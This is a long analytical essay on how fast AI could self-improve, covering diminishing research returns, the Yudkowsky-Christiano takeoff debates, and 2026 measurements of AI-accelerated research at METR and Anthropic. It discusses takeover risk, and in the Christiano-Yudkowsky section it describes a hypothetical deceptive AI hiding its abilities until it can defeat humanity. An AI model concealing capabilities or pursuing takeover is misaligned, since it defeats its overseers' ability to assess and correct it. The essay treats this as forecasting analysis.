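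Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without restocking it. The fish near the surface are caught first, and the rest are harder to reach. In another of his examples, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation, but less than one in the 2000s, though stricter testing rules may explain part of that fall. He accepts that AI could help with one cause of the decline, which is that researchers have to learn more before they can add anything new. But he argues that running out of easy discoveries is "a feature of problems, not agents", so AI researchers would face it too.

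His correction of Bostrom's history is sound, but it weakens the conclusion less than it seems to. In Solomonoff's toy model, doublings of computer speed take 2, 1, 0.5 years and so on, so the speed becomes infinite after four years. If research gets harder at the rate that Bloom and colleagues measured for chips, each doubling of speed still doubles the research effort, but each doubling also needs 15% more effort than the one before. The doublings then take 2, 1.15, 0.66 years and so on, and the speed becomes infinite after 4.7 years, a delay of about eight months.

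Thorstad has a better objection to the toy model's assumption that twice the computing power means twice the research effort. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. Suppose an AI's research ability starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each doubling of computing power. The first doubling raises it by 100%, but the seventh, from 7 to 8, raises it by only 14%. That is just below the 15% that chips require, so growth would fade from then on.

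Whether gains are linear depends on the scale, though. Ratings in chess and Go are logarithmic, and a player 400 points ahead has an expected score ten times the opponent's, wherever they are on the scale. A steady rise in rating therefore multiplies the odds of beating any given opponent. Doubling computing power can also double the number of copies of an AI that can run, even if none of them gets cleverer. Copies may duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number won't double their combined usefulness, but it would need to increase it by only 15%.

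Thorstad's point about physical limits is harder to answer with such arithmetic. The best transistors he describes are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom. An equation with a fixed β assumes that research gets harder at a smooth rate, but near a hard limit the difficulty rises without bound, and data from 1971 to 2014 don't indicate this. However, the limit applies to one way of making chips, and people could still improve chip design or software.

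### More output without more progress

Research effort can also grow without adding as much knowledge as the equations assume. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that individual researchers can produce more while science as a whole slows down, partly because everyone uses similar AI models. A scientist may save time by letting a model suggest the next experiment, but if thousands of scientists get similar suggestions from the same model, together they explore fewer ideas.

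Suppose a proof contains a mistake that each of 100 referees has a 10% chance of noticing. If the referees work independently, at least one will almost certainly find it, since the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. If they all rely on one model with one set of blind spots, the chance of finding it is still 10%, the same as with a single referee.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, applies this to AI laboratories, where the agents that work on the next model are many instances of the same trained system. A loop in which they learn from one another needs variety, and without it Salvaggio expects something like microphone feedback. Salvaggio also agrees with Karpathy that much recent progress depends on tasks a computer can score, and choosing what to investigate isn't one of them.

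Salvaggio cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents received the research questions of papers submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet published. The agents had to design a study, run it and interpret the results, and the papers' authors then graded the agents' work. The agents were competent at the engineering but did poorly at picking hypotheses and deciding what evidence would settle a question. They also carried on with approaches that had plainly failed.

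If agents generally behave like this, counting them as researchers exaggerates S in the idea production function. The weakness may not last, since Karpathy's opinion of coding agents changed completely within three months. Human scientists have it too, since they also crowd into fashionable topics. A laboratory could get more variety by training several models differently, at extra cost. The simulated debates that Kim and colleagues found would help less, because every voice in them has the same training.

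### Whether AI researchers could multiply fast enough

AI systems have advantages over people as members of a collective. MIRI notes in its reply that each person has to learn everything from the beginning, whereas a program can copy what another program knows. Chollet thought that education would take longer and specialists would become narrower as knowledge grew, but neither need happen to AI systems that share each lesson as soon as one has learned it. Their numbers could also grow much faster than ours. American research effort has doubled about every 16 years since the 1930s, while a company with enough chips can double its number of AI agents in an afternoon.

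In a comment under a summary of Thorstad's paper by Riley Harris, one reader pointed out that standard economic models produce hyperbolic growth even with strongly diminishing returns to research. The models need AI that can do most economically useful work, and an economy that can turn its output into more AI workers. A simple version has only two equations. Let N be the number of AI workers, who do all the production and all the research. Each produces an amount proportional to A, and the world spends a fixed share of output on new workers, so

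(1/N) dN/dt = sA

where s is a constant. The workforce would grow exponentially even if technology stood still, and every improvement in technology makes it grow faster. Research effort is proportional to N. Put this into the idea production function, and technology settles on a path where

(1/A) dA/dt = sA / (1 + β)

This is a hyperbola for every β of zero or more, so in this model diminishing returns delay the explosion but never prevent it. If the workforce is growing at 10% a year when technology reaches this path, the curve becomes infinite 10 years later with a β of 0, 12 years later with the β of chips, and 44 years later with the much larger β of the whole economy.

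The model leaves out land, energy and the weak links that Jones and Tonetti describe, and it assumes that AI workers can do everything. Another reader objected that Thorstad's paper is about the growth of machine intelligence, not the economy. That is fair, since an economy could grow tenfold in a decade without any machine far cleverer than a person. But then his argument does not count against explosive economic growth.

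AI workers need chips and electricity, so their numbers can't keep multiplying forever. Suppose that AI takes over all research in an economy where productivity grows at 1.5% a year, that β is 3.4, and that total research effort then doubles every year for ten years. After the decade, technology is about 3.6 times as advanced, an advance that would have taken 85 years at the old rate, and it is growing by 20% a year. If the supply of chips then stops growing and research effort levels off, growth falls to 10% a year within about 18 months, because technology has by then advanced another 23% and each researcher adds only half as much to the growth rate.

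## The view that a sharp break is still to come

Every record that gradualists rely on, from transistor counts to world output, comes from a time when people did nearly all the research. Writers who expect a sharp break think these records can't show what happens once machines take over that work. *The Problem*, a MIRI essay (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), argues that there is no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. If AI research resembles Go, machines could go from clearly worse than people at it to clearly better before governments had time to react.

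### The argument from human evolution

Yudkowsky, who helped write that essay, has long argued that general intelligence could arrive just as abruptly, because it did so once before. Scott Alexander explains the comparison in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on his later blog, Astral Codex Ten. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and roughly quadrupled again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase produced a somewhat cleverer animal, while the second led to language, mathematics, nuclear weapons and spaceships.

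Yudkowsky attributes the difference to generality. Building a nuclear power station takes physics, chemistry and metallurgy that none of our ancestors needed. Natural selection rewarded them for chipping stone axes, carrying water and outwitting one another, yet the brains that evolved for these tasks could also learn those sciences. Natural selection also adds a few genes at a time to an animal that already functions, so Yudkowsky infers that some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like mind must open up a huge number of subjects at once. If AI researchers come across a similar change, machines that have been useful but limited tools for decades could improve in many fields together.

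Alexander also scales the time human evolution took to the history of AI research. Humans separated from chimpanzees about seven million years ago, which is 1.4% of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period. AI research began in the mid-1950s, and 1.4% of its history is about one year. Alexander admits that the comparison is forced, since nothing makes engineers and natural selection work at proportional speeds.

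### Whether the threshold was for culture

Christiano replies that chimpanzees are bad at technology because natural selection did not favor skill at it. A simple change that would have improved this skill could therefore have been available for millions of years without spreading. Alexander compares this to a company that keeps improving its products but forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. AI companies always want their systems to be useful, so Christiano expects them to make such changes as they become available, and usefulness to rise more evenly.

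Other gradualists add that the threshold humans crossed was the ability to accumulate culture. AI Impacts doubts that people owe their success mainly to individual intelligence rather than to the intelligence of groups that share what they learn. Suppose each generation discovers ten useful techniques and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. The total settles at 20 techniques if each generation passes on half, 100 if it passes on 90%, and 1,000 if it passes on 99%. If nothing is lost, the total grows forever. A slightly better ability to learn from others could then produce an enormous difference in power, even if no individual became much cleverer.

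The history of our species fits this well. The oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens* are about 300,000 years old and farming is about 12,000 years old, so people with roughly modern brains lived as foragers for about 96% of that time. Great power therefore came long after the brains that made it possible. But chimpanzees raised in human homes do not learn to read or do science, so some change in the brain was also necessary. Nobody knows how large that change had to be, because nobody knows which genetic differences mattered.

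It also can't show whether AI developers will overlook a similar change. One commenter on the Alignment Forum discussion *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them better at accumulating culture?* thinks this is the real question, since simple changes must have existed for humans to evolve at all. Christiano is right that developers have a strong motive to find such changes, but people can want a useful machine without knowing how to build it, as they did for centuries before they could fly.

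Language models already learn from a vast amount of human writing, so AI has passed much of the culture threshold, and crossing it again can't produce much of a jump. But the same writing would let a machine that thinks better skip most of the 300,000 years that people needed. The comparison with evolution is therefore weak evidence for either side, and Alexander was persuaded that it deserves little weight.

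### What happens when people leave the loop

The other main argument for a break is that Good's intelligence explosion requires machines to do AI research, and people limit the speed of that research as long as they do any necessary part of it. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* explains this in terms of the share of the work that AI does. A coding assistant might do 1% of the work of making the next AI, and a later system 50%. An AI that can do everything people can would do all of it.

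Even a steady rise in the share of research done by AI can produce a sudden change at the end, for example, if AI does its part 1,000 times as fast as people would and its share rises by one percentage point a month.

| Months until AI does everything | AI's share of the work | Speed of research compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 2 times |
| 10 | 90% | 10 times |
| 5 | 95% | 20 times |
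| 1 | 99% | 91 times |
| 0 | 100% | 1,000 times |

More than 90% of the gain comes in the last month, when people stop doing the final 1% of the work. Anyone who extended the trend from the first forty months would badly underestimate what follows.

Yudkowsky used an extreme case to argue against Kurzweil, who expected Moore's law to keep its usual pace even after machines became superintelligent. A mind that ran a million times as fast as a human one would live through a year in 31 seconds, and through the time from Socrates to Alan Turing in about 21 hours. If thinking were the only thing that took time, such minds would design the next generation of chips in 47 seconds instead of eighteen months. Building and testing chips takes time too, so the true figure would be far longer, but there is no reason to expect it to stay at eighteen months.

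According to Alexander, Christiano answers that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it. The table partly supports him, since research at 91 times its old speed would already be an upheaval, but people would then have only a month's warning of the next one.

However, AI may not replace people one task at a time. To replace a researcher completely, an AI has to be good enough at every part of the job, and by then it will probably be far better than people at most parts. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars, which might be much better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough in every other way. But its researchers also argue that new technology usually takes over a job piece by piece, so the gains start before the whole job is automated. AI companies are automating their research this way, which makes the last step smaller, though that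 step still removes the limit that relying on people imposes.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when AI will become a superhuman AI researcher, meaning that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. This milestone does not require AI to do everything. They calculate from METR's study of Anthropic that AI was making the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast. All of them now expect the milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance before 2029. In the simple model above, a speed-up of 1.7 times means that AI does about 41% of the work, so their forecast requires AI to take over much more of it quickly.

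Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's study covers only AI research. An AI that outdid the best experts in every field might need data that people can collect only outside the laboratory, so the loop could close without soon producing such an AI. This is a good reason to forecast the two events separately. It doesn't show that the data would be slow to collect, and Tadepalli has not taken a firm position on that.

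Other informed people disagree more about the odds than about the mechanism. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the AI researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz puts the chance that a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 at somewhat less than even. He also thinks self-improvement will have no exact starting point, though one could still recognise that it had clearly begun, because people would be mostly uninvolved and each advance would be speeding up the next.

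### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on a blog in 2008 how fast an AI revolution would be. According to Alexander, who read the debate, Hanson expected something like the farming and industrial revolutions. Many people would improve many technologies over decades, as gears had led to steam engines and steam engines to railways, and nobody could point to the day it happened. His growth modes allow the economy to speed up enormously, but through many inventions. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers could build human-like AI, more computing power and the AI's own work would carry it far beyond people within a few hours to a few years.

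Whether the takeoff is gradual or sudden affects how people should prepare. In a gradual takeoff, they could test AI systems slightly below the human level, learn from the failures and persuade governments to act, but many companies and countries would shape the outcome and none would control it. In a sudden takeoff, whoever built the first AI to reach the human level might control everything that followed, and any method for keeping that AI safe would have to work the first time.

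Hanson also expected the first human-level machines to be copies of scanned human brains. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain scanning, which counts against that forecast but not against his general point about the number of inventors. The trading firm Jane Street hosted a debate between the two men in 2011 and arranged a panel on the same question for October 2026, according to a sponsor's message in Patel (2026), *Noam Brown*.

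### Christiano and Yudkowsky in 2021

By then Christiano had become the best-known gradualist. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will usually make it first. A slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would still transform the world, so he expected the economy and the balance of military power to change a great deal before the most powerful AI arrived. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he said that the disagreement is mostly about this earlier period.

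Yudkowsky replied to the essay in September 2021 and then discussed it with Christiano online (MIRI, 2021). He accepts that there will be precursors but argues that they need not have much effect, so a smooth improvement in a technology can produce an abrupt rise in what it does. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was close to doing so but produced almost no power. The Wright brothers' earlier machines did not fly at a fifth of the speed of the one that worked, and a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas handled a tenth as many transactions.

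Alexander gives an example in which steady progress has a sudden effect. Suppose an AI's effective IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a paper in a minor journal, but the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. People who later measured the AI's progress on the right scale would see no jump.

Yudkowsky's examples show that weak precursors are possible, but not how common they are, because he picked inventions that have a natural threshold, such as leaving the ground. Chess programs improved for decades, and a program slightly worse than the best was always nearly as useful. Language models have so far been more like chess programs, since companies found uses for each generation and then replaced it with a better one.

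Yudkowsky also argued that even if AI progressed gradually, world output might stay on its usual path until AI defeated humanity. Regulators can delay labour-saving products, and he thought AI might destroy the world before an ordinary person could buy a self-driving car. A deceptive AI could also hide its abilities. If its IQ were 200 and doubled every six months, and it needed an IQ of 800 to defeat humanity, its best plan might be to seem harmless for a year.

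### The output test

Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. He likewise expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Output now takes about twenty years to double, so in his "slow" takeoff the same proportional growth would take four years, and later only one. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* describes this as much faster than any mainstream view. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

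We can apply the test to the past by looking for times when output doubled in some period without first doubling in a period four times as long. AI Impacts found only two likely cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and the other between 10,000 and 4000 BC. The Industrial Revolution, which people often treat as a break, was slow in this sense. Christiano can fairly cite this history as precedent, though both exceptions fall in periods for which the output figures are mostly guesswork.

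The test measures economic output, which might not change much at first even if AI passed the human level. Moll and Imas expect growth in advanced economies to stay below 10% a year for the next 10 to 15 years, and even at 10%, output takes more than seven years to double. If the rest of the world grew no faster, neither of Christiano's doublings would happen in that period, and the test would be inconclusive.

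Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, proposes looking at physical technology instead. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft would make in each calendar year if AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. An answer of two would mean a slow takeoff and an answer of a hundred a fast one, regardless of what happened to the price of services such as haircuts. She suspects that many people who now expect human-level AI soon, but don't worry about it, are assuming a low number.

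### Christiano's views in November 2026

Christiano, who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave three public lectures on AI safety in Toronto in November 2026. He opened by saying there is a high risk of AI taking over within three years, meaning that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could not stop them. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he puts that risk at about 50% if development continues as fast as possible.

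In the second lecture, he said that progress cannot continue at its current pace forever, but that there was no evidence of a slowdown in the next four years. *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Scott, 2026) reports that he pointed to October's surge of AI results in mathematics, which he thought surpassed the previous decade of advances, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He considers the two fields similar. Machine learning is messier and needs more computing power for experiments, but AI companies put far more money and attention into automating it.

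Christiano told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that he sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers take no precautions that would slow them much. His main near-term worry is the closing loop, in which automation rapidly increases both the amount and the quality of the work that goes into AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as doubting that the transition will look smooth.

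These odds fit a continuous takeoff, which can be very quick, but they fit his output test less well. A four-year doubling that ended in 2027 would have required growth of about 19% a year since 2023, which has not happened. So if superintelligence arrived in 2027, it would come before the economic upheaval that Christiano expected weaker AI to cause. Yudkowsky would have been right about the order of events, even if every measure of AI ability had risen smoothly. The takeoff could still count as "slow" under the test if superintelligent machines then needed several years to build factories and power stations.

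### How often technology has jumped

Alexander calls the two men's trading of examples "reference class tennis", because each can always find another comparison. AI Impacts instead tried to count the jumps in a few dozen measures of technical progress, such as the speed of travel, the size of ships and the power of explosives. Its researchers chose many of these measures because somebody had suggested that they contained a jump.

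AI Impacts measures a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If ship size doubled every 50 years and one new ship was four times as large as the trend predicted, the jump would equal 100 years of progress. The researchers must judge which trend to extend, since a straight line and an exponential through the same points give jumps of different sizes.

Nuclear weapons are the most famous of the ten clear jumps AI Impacts found that equalled more than a century of earlier progress. The Hiroshima bomb weighed about 4.4 tonnes and released as much energy as 15,000 tonnes of TNT, or about 3,400 times as much per tonne as TNT. Chemists had spent centuries getting from gunpowder to explosives only a few times as strong. AI Impacts estimated that the jump equalled about 7,000 years of earlier progress. It found no clear jump in explosive energy per dollar, because the first bombs were so expensive.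 Five months before Hiroshima, American aircraft had burned much of Tokyo with ordinary incendiaries. So whether the bomb was a break depends partly on whether one measures energy per tonne or destruction per dollar.

The bomb is also an example of how evidence can point to a jump before it happens. By the late nineteenth century, geologists had reason to think the earth was older than the sun could be if the sun were powered by gravity or any chemical fuel. The sun therefore had to contain an unknown and much stronger source of energy. Yudkowsky treats the human brain as a similar clue that a much stronger kind of intelligence exists. It is a weaker clue, because nobody has ruled out that brains are a larger or better-trained version of what AI systems already are.

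The AI Impacts study gives a low starting probability that any particular measure of AI will jump by a century's worth of progress at its earlier rate. The probability should be even lower for an ordinary measure, because the study's sample was full of suspected jumps. The study also leaves out cases where a quantity rises from zero, such as the number of scooters of a new brand on its first day of production. Believers in a break could say that true machine intelligence would also be a rise from zero. AI Impacts answers that anything important enough to change the economy would also cause a jump in some older and broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

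A low rate of jumps is much weaker evidence about how fast AI will change the world. An eightfold leap on a measure that doubles every six months equals only 18 months of progress, far too little to count as a large discontinuity. Closing the feedback loop might not produce a jump at all. AI Impacts acknowledges that each step would be only a little faster than the last, though the whole could feel like a jump to the people living through it. The group also objects that feedback is common and rarely becomes fast and lasting enough to dominate everything else. Its researchers would change their minds if measurements of the loop's parts implied very fast growth.

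## Whether AI progress has left its earlier trend

The main measurements relevant to the speed of the feedback loop show AI improving faster than it used to. But the change appears around 2024, in October 2025 or in February 2026, depending on the measurement, which makes a single cause less likely.

### Time horizons

At METR, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed to rate AI models by the length of the tasks they can do. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to the models. For each model they fitted a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time t rises:

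chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here b sets how steeply the chance falls. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person an hour, though it may finish them in minutes. It may also fail some tasks that take a person only ten minutes.

METR first found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) put the doubling time at 3.6 months. The table adds estimates for the years in between from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025).

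| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend | 7 months (about 210 days) | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| METR's November 2026 update | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | 10 times |

At the old rate, models go from one-hour tasks to tasks of a little over three hours in a year. At the new rate, they reach ten-hour tasks in a year, which used to take 23 months.

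The pace of growth seems to have changed once and held steady since, although the shrinking doubling times look like the start of a hyperbola. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, had already calculated growth of about ten times a year from METR's previous set of estimates, before the November update. The rate before 2024 was about three times a year.

Some of the measured growth in time horizons may come from the scale itself. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though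 both are tenfold increases. This could have made AI's earlier progress look faster than it was, but it can't explain the recent pace, because the best models had already passed that range by March 2025, with horizons of about an hour.

The human times are uncertain too. METR had averaged people's successful attempts at each task and treated the result as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed attempts and guessed times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that affects every task equally shifts the whole line without changing its slope. One untested possibility is that METR may have used stronger people to time the harder tasks. If so, those times are too short, and AI has been improving faster than the chart suggests.

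The latest horizons are the least certain. In January 2026 the best model had a horizon of about five hours. The old trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed 24. By March, Cotra called that guess much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached about 12 hours. But METR had few tasks left that were hard enough to test it, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Kinniment and colleagues used harder tasks in November and found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, close to Cotra's original guess. Five hours would have grown to about 16 in a year at the old rate and about 50 at the new one. The comparison is loose because the two sets of tasks differ, but the level public models have reached is less surprising than the doubling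 time.

### Whether the trend holds outside tests

METR's main tasks have answers that a computer can check, and AI companies train their models heavily on such work. METR also gave models tasks that need judgement. It asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models some of its own office work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

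*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizons that forecasters infer from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the new rate, so if the gap stayed constant, real work would trail the benchmarks by 18 months. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Four months is a short record, but if the pattern continues, benchmarks will increasingly overstate what AI can do in real work.

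### Pretraining loss

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, or token. The loss from this stage measures how badly it predicts. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After the first three words, the model gives "chocolate" some probability p. The loss is the average over all the tokens in a text:

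loss = average of −ln(p)

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. Calculating loss doesn't require timing people on tasks or judging whether an answer is good.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code, which the models had not seen in training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

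*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Falling from 0.76 to that range would take about five or six months at the new rate and roughly three years at the old one.

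The sevenfold figure depends on an earlier decline in loss that was too uneven to be much of a trend. Between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, loss fell by 0.08, about as much as the fitted line falls from 2022 to early 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Loss therefore fell in one step, stayed nearly flat for a long stretch, and then fell again. We can't tell from this record alone whether the second fall is also a single step.

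The flat stretch may also be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed the way it cuts text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so an uncorrected change could have hidden real progress. Mowshowitz also reports that Toby Ord is suspicious of the whole graph's shape, and that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small. A company can also lower its loss on code simply by training on more code. The 2026 fall may still be real, but these problems make the "seven times" figure uncertain.

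More computing power is the obvious rival explanation. In the standard scaling law,

loss = E + A/C^α

where C is the computing power used in training and E is a floor that no amount of it can get below. If C grows by the same percentage every year, the part above the floor shrinks by the same percentage, so each year's fall is smaller than the last. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham accordingly say that standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. OpenAI must have increased C unusually fast, found better methods, or both. A graph of loss against computing power instead of dates would help to separate these, and Raschka asks for one.

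Growth in time horizons had already sped up while OpenAI's loss was flat. Those gains came largely from training after pretraining, in which models practise on tasks that a computer can score. Pretraining started to improve again in early 2026. This resembles Kurzweil's sequence of computing technologies, in which a new source of progress takes over as an older one slows. In this case, however, the older one had not visibly slowed.

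### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most direct evidence about the feedback loop because it includes models the company hadn't released. It relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A model's score depends on the difficulty of the questions it solves, so models that took different tests can be compared. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To detect acceleration, the company fits two straight lines to the scores and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

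METR estimates this ratio at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). By that estimate, the year from October 2025 brought about as much progress as two years at the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

Public scores show nothing like this, at least up to March 2026. In Epoch AI's index, the best public model scored 144.6 at the end of March 2025, 150.0 in August, 155.1 in December and 158.6 the following March, a rise of about 15 points a year in every interval. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the scores of public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Anthropic's Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but thinks the scores of Anthropic's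 internal models rule that out. METR gives two possible explanations for its lower estimate of 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

METR estimates that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the present acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica reports that METR is confident the explanation isn't faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. The evidence for these judgements is mostly secret. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", and METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can check some of the evidence that progress has sped up,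 but they have to trust METR about the cause.

Small differences in the estimate matter because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, if AI is plausibly the cause. In its public August report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version stated this less confidently, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The uncertainty in the estimate runs from 1.3 to 3, so it is unclear whether the company is above or below 2.

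### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the overall pace takes much more than a doubling of researchers' speed. Progress comes from more training compute as well as from better methods. If the two had contributed equally and compute kept its old pace, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If progress in methods depends equally on labour and experiments, in the form

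progress ∝ √(labour × experiments)

then tripling it with the same experiments takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times. She raises this to perhaps ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report that its internal models make them about 12 times as productive.

Other measurements are lower. In a May survey by METR (2026), participants' median estimates were that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and METR gives reasons to doubt even that. Participants put the gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected it to rise more slowly, to 2.5 times, by March 2027. The survey predates the models Anthropic was using in the autumn.

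Anthropic's code output rose about eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, but this record is harder to interpret. Kwa, whose colleagues at METR partly disagree, infers that researchers became more than twice as productive. If coding used to be half their work and the two halves combine as in the formula above, an eightfold rise in code gives √8, or 2.8 times the output. But if every line of code needed a fixed amount of other work, such as planning, staff could only have doubled their code, even with instant coding. So either the other work sped up as well, or much of the new code is worth less than the old. One reader suggested that the new code is worth less, saying that teams now test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before. The study of GitHub developers also suggests this.

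The share of research tasks that Claude leads at Anthropic rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. A straight line through those two points reaches 90% around the end of 2027, while a logistic curve reaches it by about February 2027. Narayanan objects that even a share near 100% would not necessarily mean faster progress.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot experiment that avoids some of these problems. Researchers randomly assigned people to use one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same training program run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast. The experiment comes close to testing for the chain reaction, in which each generation of models speeds up the work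 that leads to the next. But speeding up a program is among the easiest kinds of research to score, and a pilot with one task is weak evidence of how much the models help with choosing what to study.

### Computing power for experiments

METR's confidence about training compute leaves another kind of computing power open. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. His formula, which comes from Greenblatt, is

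software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

If AI triples researchers' effective labour and the company triples their experimental compute, software progress also triples. Tripling the labour alone would make progress 1.8 times as fast, so AI's help accounts for only about 40% of the increase. Tadepalli also gets a share below 50%, compared with METR's 80%.

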